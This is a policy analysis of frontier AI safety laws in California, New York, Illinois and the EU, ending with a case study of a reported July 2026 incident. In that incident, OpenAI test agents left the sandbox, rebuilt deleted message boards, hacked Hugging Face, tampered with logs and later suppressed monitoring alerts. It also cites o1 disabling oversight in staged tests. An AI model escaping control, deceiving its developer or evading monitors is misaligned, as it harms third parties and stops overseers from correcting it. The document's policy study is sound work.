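The experts Newsom recruited after vetoing SB 1047 published their advice in June 2025. Wiener turned much of it into SB 53 within weeks, and legislators narrowed the bill before passing it in September. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, but Governor Hochul insisted on replacing most of it with California's wording.

### What the California policy report advised

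*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. Its account of the dangers comes from the International AI Safety Report, which separates malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses. In this scheme, malfunctions are unintended harms, including loss of control as well as biased and false answers. This is probably why SB 53's findings use the word "malfunctions".

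The working group found clear evidence that AI had already caused harm through scams, sexual abuse images, bias and breaches of privacy. Evidence about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but still unclear. Some experts expected harm to whole societies within months, and others thought it was decades away. SB 53's findings give the three uncertain dangers as examples, but none of the proven harms.

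The evidence on weapons mostly concerned models' knowledge. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The evidence on loss of control came from staged tests. In one, the scenario indicated that OpenAI's o1 was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, and the model tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues described such behaviour as benign so far but a possible sign of worse to come. Neither kind of evidence measures how likely a model is to help kill 50 people.

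In response to this uncertainty, the working group proposed "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce information for later lawmakers. Companies would publish their safety practices and test results, outsiders would check them, and officials would collect reports of incidents. The group pointed to tobacco and oil companies, which told the public that the science was uncertain even though their own research had revealed serious dangers. Disclosure can also help whichever scenario turns out to be real. Published test results can reveal a model's skill at biology or its tendency to evade monitors, whereas a rule that makes laboratories screen DNA orders helps only against biological attacks.

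Bommasani and colleagues wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the harm it would do, so their advice did not mean waiting for a disaster. They called third-party risk assessment "essential" because developers alone can't fully understand their models' risks, and they wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers.

Two of their recommendations later gave opponents useful arguments. The first was to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond that of earlier technology such as search engines. The second was to start incident reporting with "a tightly defined set of harms", since broad criteria in other industries had sometimes made useful reports hard to find.

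### What SB 53 lost between July and September 2025

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the safety duties on 9 July and tied them to the working group's phrase "trust, but verify". A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) strengthened the bill, partly by adding yearly independent audits from 2030.

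Most of the cuts came in two rounds. San Francisco Public Press reported that the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which deliberates in secret on such bills, released a weaker version on 29 August, and that a longer set of amendments followed on 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes in its September analysis.

| Provision | July version | Final version | Scenario that lost coverage |
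|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Model conducts or assists in one | Model acts with no meaningful human oversight | Hackers direct an attack with a model's help |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight | A model commits arson, or commits theft under loose supervision |
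| Counting harm | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident | A year-long campaign of smaller attacks |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury | A thief has a model but hasn't yet hurt anyone with it |
| Loss of control | Reportable after death, injury or financial damage | Reportable after death or injury | An escaped model wipes a company's records |
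| Deception of the developer | Reportable whenever it happens outside a test | Reportable if it also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | A model hides its actions, but the danger is unclear |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | A company overlooks or conceals a danger inside its own systems |
| Attorney General's power over scope | Could redefine which large developers the law covers | Yearly advice to the legislature | A rich developer reaches the frontier with less computation |
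| Exclusions | None | Public information, lawful federal activity, falls in share value, and software combinations to which the model contributed little | Weapons help that repeats published methods; a lawful military operation; a stock market crash |

Legislators rewrote the July version's list of dangerous capabilities when they moved it into the definition of catastrophic risk. The move alone need not have changed the law's coverage.

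The change to the rule on stolen weights affects both misuse and loss of control. Suppose a criminal group copies a model's weights in March, spends the summer training away its refusals, and sells access to people who want to make weapons. The July version would have required the developer to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it. Under the final version, the developer doesn't have to report anything until somebody is hurt, perhaps in October, and it realises that its stolen model was responsible. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute added that weights leaving a company could be a sign of loss of control, since a model might have copied itself out.

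The final law also dropped two other early warnings. In July, Wiener agreed that companies should tell the Attorney General the first time a model crossed certain capability thresholds they had set for themselves. That could have alerted the state to a model with dangerous knowledge of pathogens before anyone misused it. The July version also required a company that released a model despite a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons. The final law requires only summaries of the risk assessments and their results.

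Companies' assessments of models they use internally became confidential. Large developers send summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, normally every three months. Officials can still learn that a model has been getting around oversight inside a laboratory, but outside researchers can't check the company's account.

Removing audits also weakened the law, more against loss of control during development than against misuse after release. An auditor would have checked whether a company was following its safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough to judge. Outsiders can test a public chatbot for help with weapons, but only the company, or an auditor it lets in, can see how an unreleased model behaves on the company's own servers.

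Removing the Attorney General's power narrowed the bill less than it may seem, because the July version already barred the Attorney General from extending coverage to poorly funded developers, or those far behind the frontier, without new legislation. The Attorney General could not have used the power to cover Newsom's example of a small, specialised model.

One change broadened the law by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50. It came after the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Wiener at a hearing where the figure of 100 had come from. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later told the San Francisco Public Press, "We had to pick a number." The figure is therefore very weak evidence of how large a disaster anyone expected.

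### Who asked for the cuts in California

The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations made the most detailed requests, in a July letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced. They objected to the phrases "assist in a cyberattack" and "limited human intervention" because existing software could do both. They called it contradictory to count both a single incident and a course of conduct. They also wanted legislators to merge the overlapping definitions, curb the Attorney General's power, and exclude public information, federal operations and contributions that weren't material.

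By September legislators had done all of this, at least in part. The changes match the requests too closely to be a coincidence, although others may have asked for the same things. The associations had also suggested leaving out blackmail and theft by deception, but extortion and "theft by false pretense" stayed in the law. Nor did they get the 60 days they wanted for companies to correct violations before facing a penalty.

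The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, criticized the bill for covering evasion of human control, which it called a "highly abstract" risk. It warned that companies might be investigated for what a model could do rather than what it had done. Industry groups persuaded legislators to narrow the misuse that counts as a catastrophe, but legislators kept evasion of human control in the definition.

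It is less clear who wanted the other cuts. The July letter asked for clearer reporting triggers, but not for limiting reports of stolen weights to cases of injury or for removing the audits, which the committee added only at the July hearing. Mebust said the late changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had edited particular lines, Wiener's staff said they could not answer. Officials later declined to release his correspondence with the industry, which state law shields from public view, the newspaper reported in 2026.

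The large AI companies took different positions:

- **Anthropic** endorsed the bill and gave Wiener's office technical assistance. It argued in its letter of support that without a law, companies might cut back their safety programs to keep up with competitors. It also spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill.
- **OpenAI** did not endorse it. In a letter to Newsom, it asked that the state treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. The final law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept some federal rules in this way. After the signing, OpenAI said it was pleased with the "critical path toward harmonization", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.
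- **Meta** called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it, but also put money into political groups that oppose state AI regulation.
- **Google** took no public position.

These positions fit a law that mostly required what the leading companies were already doing. Anthropic itself wrote that the bill would formalize existing practices. Two trade groups whose members include some of these companies, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still urged Newsom to veto it.

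### How New York adopted California's wording

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The RAISE Act's reporting rule was deliberately broad. A company had to report the theft or escape of a model, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. A spokesman for State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the act's Senate sponsor, said they had written the provision on stolen weights to close a loophole.

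New York's governor can wait until the end of the year to sign a bill and can negotiate amendments in private, which gave the act's opponents about six months to fight it. Leading the Future, a political action committee with more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the act and its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. The American Innovators Network, also backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on online advertisements and sent text messages warning that the act would destroy jobs.

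Hochul also raised money for her re-election from both sides. Bores co-hosted an event with AI experts and engineers that brought in nearly $250,000, and the investor Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, helped her raise money in San Francisco. Of 79 letters to legislators about the act, 73 supported it, and a poll found 84% of New Yorkers in favour, so public opinion doesn't explain the rewrite.

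Hochul signed the act on 19 December, and on 8 January Gounardes and Bores introduced the amendments she had required. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that venture capitalists had applied "a lot of pressure" during the negotiations and that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach to reporting. His account is stronger evidence of influence than anything on the record in California, because he took part in the negotiations. But Hochul also had a reason unrelated to donations, because matching California's law would spare companies from following two sets of rules.

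The amendments removed New York's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk and replaced its broad reporting rule with a narrower one. As in California, companies must now report stolen weights only after a death or injury. The original New York rule could have required a company to report a theft within days, even if no one had been hurt.

New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, while California allows 15 days. The shorter deadline could save lives if a model is still doing damage, but if a model is stolen or escapes, the 72 hours now begin only after somebody has been hurt. California limits fines to $1 million per violation. New York kept a higher limit of $3 million for repeat violations, although the original act had allowed up to $30 million.

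### Why companies backed Illinois's stricter law

Illinois legislators copied California's definitions in 2026 but restored the independent audit that California had dropped. They also strengthened companies' internal whistleblower channels and barred local governments from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The maximum fines match New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

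The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, that the House passed it unanimously, and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, he said the states had to act because Congress and the president had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

The companies' earlier arguments suggest why they supported a stricter law. OpenAI had wanted one consistent set of rules, and a third state with the same definitions brought that closer. Crowell & Moring described the three laws as essentially a national framework. Anthropic had argued that disclosure rules protect careful companies from less careful competitors, and an audit makes it harder for those competitors to publish a good plan and ignore it. Both companies can also easily afford an auditor. This doesn't prove their motives,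 but their support shows that the largest developers don't always oppose stricter oversight, so it is risky to assume that they were behind the removal of California's audits.

### Lobbying or thin evidence

The San Francisco Public Press describes the changes in California and New York as a move "from prevention to forensics", in which companies document disasters instead of warning about them. This description fits New York well, because the amendments removed the original act's power to keep a dangerous model off the market and most of its requirements for early warnings.

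It fits California less well. SB 53 never gave the state power to block a release, so lobbyists couldn't have removed that power. The final law still has duties that apply before any harm, such as following a published safety plan. In both states, companies must report a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The newspaper is right that this requirement depends on the company itself predicting a very large disaster, which it has little incentive to do.

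The other explanation is that the drafters chose transparency because they didn't know which scenario to expect. The sponsors wrote in their letter of support that SB 53 was meant to address hacking, biological attacks and loss of control and to "gather more evidence about" them. Woodside said, "we don't really know what the harms are going to be". Wiener had also chosen disclosure by early July, before the late cuts. But Newsom had vetoed his stricter bill less than a year earlier, so Wiener had a political reason to write a milder one regardless of the evidence.

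Thin evidence is a poor explanation for the cuts. A legislature that wants to learn about rare disasters should collect reports of near misses, because they are much more common. Stolen weights and escapes that hurt nobody are near misses, and SB 53's final text leaves most of them out. The working group did advise defining incidents narrowly at first, to prevent a flood of trivial reports. But that reason doesn't apply to the theft of a frontier model's weights, which is neither common nor trivial.

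Thin evidence also doesn't explain which dangers stayed in the definition. The working group put hacking and loss of control in the same uncertain category, yet legislators kept evasion of control and removed help for human hackers. The trade associations' argument about marginal risk explains this better. Criminals could already buy hacking tools and hire experts, so a model that assists them adds to an old danger, whereas no earlier software could deliberately evade its developer's control. But that argument depends on how much danger a model adds. If a model lets amateurs do what once took specialists, the added danger is large, and SB 53's definition still excludes it.

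## How the EU's list of systemic risks was negotiated

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act followed the pattern of EU product-safety law. It sorted uses of AI by how dangerous they were and put most duties on whoever sold the finished system, such as software for screening job applicants. A company that supplied a pre-trained model for such a system only had to cooperate with the seller, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a history of these rules. The proposal had no category for a general model that could help with many tasks, including everyday ones such as hiring and homework and dangerous ones such as making nerve agents.

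### From product safety to a systemic-risk tier

National governments were the first to add general-purpose AI to the text. In December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, they agreed to extend some of the rules for high-risk uses to general-purpose systems and left the details to the Commission. They had been working on this before the launch. A provider could avoid the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use. That might keep a chatbot out of a hospital, but it would not stop a terrorist from misusing the system.

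The European Parliament went further in June 2023. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes its version as requiring developers of foundation models (an earlier name for general-purpose models) to identify and reduce foreseeable threats to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* attributes the political urgency behind this step to ChatGPT. Parliament listed the values to protect but did not specify how a model might endanger them.

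In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models. Their joint paper called for codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023) quotes the paper's objection to "untested norms" and its preference for regulating applications of AI rather than the technology itself. Fortune (2023) described the move as unexpected.

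France and Germany also had companies to protect, including the French startup Mistral and Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known developer. They argued that homegrown developers such as Mistral would suffer, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended one meeting early over the dispute. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, said he would have put the Act's chances that day at "maybe 0% or 10%".

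Regulating applications makes sense for hiring software, because somebody sells it for that purpose and can test it for bias, but it works badly for the largest disasters. Nobody sells an application for making nerve agents, and a model that escapes during training has no application yet. But the three governments' reported objections were to binding duties and their cost, and there is no sign that they disputed any particular scenario.

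Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code if it came with binding duties. They wanted rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing for models with systemic risk, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that, under the final compromise, codes would complement the rules and not replace them. Negotiators settled the issue within the first 22 hours of the talks that began on 6 December, and Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed".

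That is true of the binding duties, but the tier itself came more from the Commission and the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council. They drafted the compromise and borrowed part of its structure from the EU's Digital Services Act, which already required the largest online platforms to assess "systemic risks" such as disinformation.

### How the definition changed in its last weeks

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 28 November, contains an early definition of systemic risk that is largely economic: a "serious negative impact on products, capital and services" and on society. Negotiators had rewritten the definition by 6 December, the date of the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023).

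| | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | Products, capital, services and society, including national security, public policy and public health | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole | As on 6 December |
| Role of a model's reach | Separate ground for classifying a model | Needed in addition to harm | Alternative to harm |
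| Risks arising from a model's development | Not mentioned | Included | Included |
| List of scenarios | None | In a recital | In recital 110 |

The final Act replaced "and" with "or", so foreseeable harm to public safety can be enough to make a risk systemic, even if the model has no significant reach. Suppose a specialist supplier sells a powerful model to only thirty laboratories, and one of them uses it to make a nerve agent. Under the wording of 6 December, the supplier could have argued that the risk was not systemic because a model with so few customers had no significant reach.

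Adding the word "development" helped the Act cover loss of control. The earlier draft covered risks from selling or using a model, which would leave out a model that sabotaged its developer's systems during training. The final Act keeps the word, but its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could cite that exclusion to argue that its duties start only when the model goes on the market.

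### Where the scenarios came from

The list of scenarios was probably added to the text between 28 November and 6 December. The note of 28 November has no such list, but the 6 December draft has one in nearly the same words as the final recital 110.

The draft doesn't show who proposed the list. It attributes a different recital, on summaries of training data, to Parliament, but doesn't attribute this one to anyone. It marks changes against an earlier "Commission compromise proposal", so the Commission was probably handling the text, though anyone in the talks could have suggested the list.

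Most of the recital's wording comes from two international documents that were only weeks old at the time. One is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), a voluntary code that the G7 governments agreed on and the European Commission published on 30 October 2023. The recital repeats the code's list of risks almost word for word, from lower "barriers to entry" for weapons to a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city".

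The other source is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from a summit in Britain on 1 and 2 November. It contains the recital's phrase about intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control", which explains why the recital states that "international approaches" had identified these concerns.

France, Germany and Italy had endorsed both documents, but within weeks they were resisting binding rules on the models that the documents described. The scenarios may have been easy to add because the governments had already acknowledged these dangers in public. In its code, the G7 asked companies to "devote attention" to the risks "as appropriate", whereas the recital helps to interpret a law with fines.

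The drafters left out the G7 code's mention of "non-state actors" in its discussion of weapons and its remark that offensive cyber capabilities can also be useful for defence. The recital also omits Bletchley's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". After 6 December, negotiators removed "or otherwise harmful" from a phrase about illegal, false and discriminatory content, as a comparison with the final recital on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website shows. This made it slightly harder to treat lawful but damaging content as a systemic risk.

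### The risk list in the Code's four versions

The Act left it to a code of practice to specify which tests companies should run, since a recital can't do so. Independent chairs appointed by the AI Office wrote the code between late 2024 and July 2025. They received 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 on the second.

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks without ranking them. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, describes how the second draft split the list into two tiers. Weapons and loss of oversight were among the "systemic risks", while threats to infrastructure, public security and fundamental rights became "additional risks for consideration". The third draft renamed the lower tier "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks", which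 sounded even more optional.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second and third drafts, December 2024 and March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Compulsory; "loss of oversight" in the second draft | Compulsory |
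| Large-scale manipulation | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Optional by March 2025 | Signatories must consider it but may decide it isn't systemic |
| Automated AI research | Listed | No longer a separate risk by March 2025 | Listed only as a capability that can be a source of risk |

Torchio and Goodger write that discrimination was demoted in the second draft. The final Code dropped the two labelled tiers, but it still treats the four compulsory risks differently from the rest. Torchio and Goodger nevertheless write that the final version "does not distinguish between systemic risks", and they welcome this.

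Automated AI research is now treated as a source of risk rather than as a disaster in itself, which changed its classification more than its importance. The new treatment fits better, because a model doesn't harm anyone just by improving other models, but it could speed up every other danger on the list and leave staff unable to follow what it had changed. The drawback is that a company no longer has to write a separate assessment of it.

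The final version also lost whistleblower protections. This matters most for loss of control, because employees may be the only people who see an unreleased model evade its monitors. Torchio and Goodger add that companies must give the AI Office a full report only when they release a model, when a dangerous capability may already have existed for months. They want a later revision to require interim reports before release.

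### Speculative risks or documented harms?

In its *EU AI Act* (2024), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made the most detailed case against the first list. It called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". It considered help with weapons a remote concern, and thought manipulation depended too much on context for anyone to measure or reduce it by working on the model alone. It also argued that automated research was not a risk at all, and the chairs' later drafts in effect accepted this point.

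The company's main complaint was that the list left out ordinary businesses and agencies deploying AI badly, which it expected to cause most large-scale harm. Its examples include faulty AI-written code that causes a worldwide outage, like the one that followed a flawed update by the security firm CrowdStrike in 2024, and a system that misjudges who should receive unemployment benefits. Neither example involves a criminal or a model escaping human control. Recital 110 also supports this view, since it mentions major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors before the G7 list.

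Hugging Face suspected that the list followed the interests of the largest developers, whose own safety plans already concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Such a list would require little extra work from those companies, while smaller ones would have to prepare for dangers on which researchers had no agreed methods. Hugging Face has its own interest here, because many of the developers who use its platform are small. But the list does overlap with the largest developers' plans, which may help explain why so many large companies later signed.

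Its word "speculative" is harder to defend now. By mid-2025 a model had outperformed most expert virologists in tests, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Neither event was a catastrophe, and the complaint about definitions is still reasonable. A stronger reason to keep rare disasters on a compulsory list is that companies have much less incentive to pay for tests of something that has never happened than to fix faults that customers meet every day, which they already have evidence of and commercial reasons to fix.

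Civil society groups, by contrast, objected that serious harms to rights had become optional, though they did not necessarily want loss of control removed. Critics of the second draft said its hierarchy contradicted recital 110 and Article 3(65), which names fundamental rights alongside public safety. Critics of the third draft said it put corporate interests ahead of human rights. The research group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that industry had privileged access through meetings and special workshops, and members of the working groups said the Commission became less open around the time of the third draft.

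The legal part of this argument is persuasive. Nothing in Article 3(65) ranks a risk to public security above a risk to fundamental rights, so the ranking was the drafters' own choice. The evidence about companies' influence is weaker, because the workshops show only that they had opportunities to ask for changes, not who asked for discrimination to become an optional risk.

### Did the list go beyond the Act?

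Companies, mostly foreign ones, opposed strict measures on both risk and copyright and repeatedly threatened not to sign the Code, according to Torchio and Goodger. The Trump administration also tried to influence the drafting. Some experts argued that the Code stretched the Act's principles.

This objection is hard to sustain against the four compulsory risks. Recital 110 names weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and unintended issues of control. Manipulation has a looser basis in the recital's references to disinformation and democratic processes. The objection is stronger against procedures such as bringing in outside evaluators, because the Act requires companies to evaluate their models but does not specify who must do it.

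The chairs' drafting principles in Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) address both camps, though the chairs name neither. They wanted stricter measures for higher risks "or uncertain risks of severe harm". On this view, companies should not ignore the possibility that a model could escape control just because it is uncertain, if the result would be bad enough. The chairs also wrote that the absence of a specific measure "does not absolve" companies from dealing with a systemic risk, so a danger missing from the compulsory list could still fall under the Act.

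The chairs promised small companies simpler ways to comply. They expected the safety rules to apply to only a few providers, and wanted anyone who modified an existing model to be responsible only for the modification. They said the Act was their main guide to what the Code should cover. Their response addresses the complaint about cost better than the one about rights. A company with limited staff will spend its time on the risks it has to assess, and so will an understaffed AI Office.

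### Signatures and refusals

The companies that refused parts of the Code gave reasons that had little to do with its catastrophe scenarios. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act, but he did not single out loss of control or any other risk on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the list. It objected to the other parts as harmful to innovation and particularly criticized the copyright rules.

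Signing is only weak evidence that a company finds the scenarios plausible. Torchio and Goodger report that the AI Office offered signatories a one-year grace period and leniency on fines, so even a company that dismissed loss of control as fantasy would have had a good reason to sign.

### The simplification package

In May 2025 a report that the Commission might pause the AI Act suggested that none of this might take effect on time. According to Torchio and Goodger, the Commission had considered a pause only if technical standards ran late. It later proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws. Negotiations on the AI part failed in April 2026 over exceptions for machines and a ban on apps that undress people in photographs, according to heise online's *Blockade in Brussels*. Lawmakers then agreed on later dates for high-risk systems.

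The reported changes leave the definition of systemic risk, recital 110 and the Code's four compulsory risks as they were. They do affect discrimination, one of the harms that civil society groups wanted on the list. The text of the amendments on artificialintelligenceact.eu lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The same provision states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. This makes it easier for a company to test its model for discrimination, but the company can still conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk.

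## Incident reporting tested by the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. It was the first public case of frontier models escaping their developer's test environment and attacking another company on a large scale. California officials nevertheless concluded that OpenAI had no legal duty to report it.

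### From the first escape to discovery

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the intrusion. The company had been measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. It had also cut off the test environment from the open internet.

A fuller account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), traces the trouble to training runs in May. Agents, copies of a model that each work on a task, began leaving messages for one another on shared internal software, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the extent of the agents' activity. Their staff repaired the software, which also deleted the messages, but by 8 July the agents had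 rebuilt their message board and were back on the internet.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the hacking test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Some agents looked for answers elsewhere. Starting on 10 July, they broke into Hugging Face, where they took control of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. About 700 agents joined the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). An unreleased research model caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The intrusion did not improve the agents' test scores.

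Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says that its monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and that its staff linked the alarm to the attack the next day. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. The date of discovery matters because reporting deadlines usually run from it.

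No person wanted the intrusion to happen, so it was not misuse. It was loss of control if OpenAI could not reliably correct or stop the models. The repair of 5 July failed within three days, which suggests that OpenAI couldn't do so for a time. After 19 July the company stopped the tests and locked the research model away, so the loss of control ended once the staff understood what was happening.

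### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law's text, as AGORA reproduces it, recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this kills or injures a person
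- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes true and does harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies or suffers an injury because of it
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

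New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena's July analysis of these categories for the Institute for Law & AI. Only California's duties were in force that month.

The categories for stolen weights and loss of control don't apply because the intrusion injured nobody. Even an escape by seven hundred agents falls outside the rule if no one is hurt. The rule would apply if one agent disrupted a hospital's records and a patient was injured after receiving the wrong drug.

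The category for materialized catastrophic risk also fails to cover the intrusion, because the harm was smaller than SB 53's definition of catastrophe requires. The agents' conduct met two of the definition's three conduct criteria, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control. Legislators described this kind of conduct quite accurately, but wrote a reporting rule that applies only after it has done enormous harm. Arnold and Llerena point out that the government would already know by then.

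The remaining possibility is that the models deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have done so by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, but the public record did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The evaluation exclusion probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, since the intrusion fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

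### What the August reports added

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). These reports strengthen the evidence of deception. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting it, partly by trying to tamper with logs. According to Mission Local, the agents faked parts of the record of their own activity.

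OpenAI could argue that software for grading answers is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. That argument is weaker for activity logs, which exist so that people can check what an agent did. But the escape seems to have depended much more on inattention than on deception. The agents left messages on OpenAI's systems for weeks, and an internal team saw some of them. A model that escapes because nobody understands the warning signs may never need to deceive anyone, in which case this category won't cover the escape.

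The evaluation exclusion looks even weaker than in July. The statute excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, but OpenAI was testing for hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion as covering OpenAI's safety evaluation. Some of the earlier conduct took place during training, which wasn't an evaluation.

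OpenAI itself supplied some of the evidence of increased catastrophic risk. It called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that, without sufficient safeguards, its models could find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems. That comes close to saying that a large unsupervised cyberattack had become more likely. However, the deception itself has to demonstrate the increased risk, and a doctored test log is much weaker evidence of possible casualties than the break-in is.

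By the end of August, there were respectable arguments both for and against OpenAI having to report. A later discovery fits the deception category better. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That internal use did not involve an evaluation, but the company would still have to judge whether the agents had used deception and how much the catastrophic risk had risen.

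Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company often can't make such judgments without an investigation, while reports are supposed to give officials a reason to investigate. They would require companies to report events that reveal something unexpected, such as an advanced hacking ability or a failed safeguard, even if nobody can prove deception.

### The state's position in August

The Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the intrusion on 10 August, more than two weeks before the detailed reports came out. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to force AI companies to report all their security breaches.

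This is a good reason to leave out an ordinary theft of passwords from OpenAI's payroll department, but not to leave out an attack that the company's own models carried out. Covering that sort of event is what distinguishes an AI law from a general law on data breaches.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. If so, legislators knowingly set the thresholds above anything that had happened by 2025. She also said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

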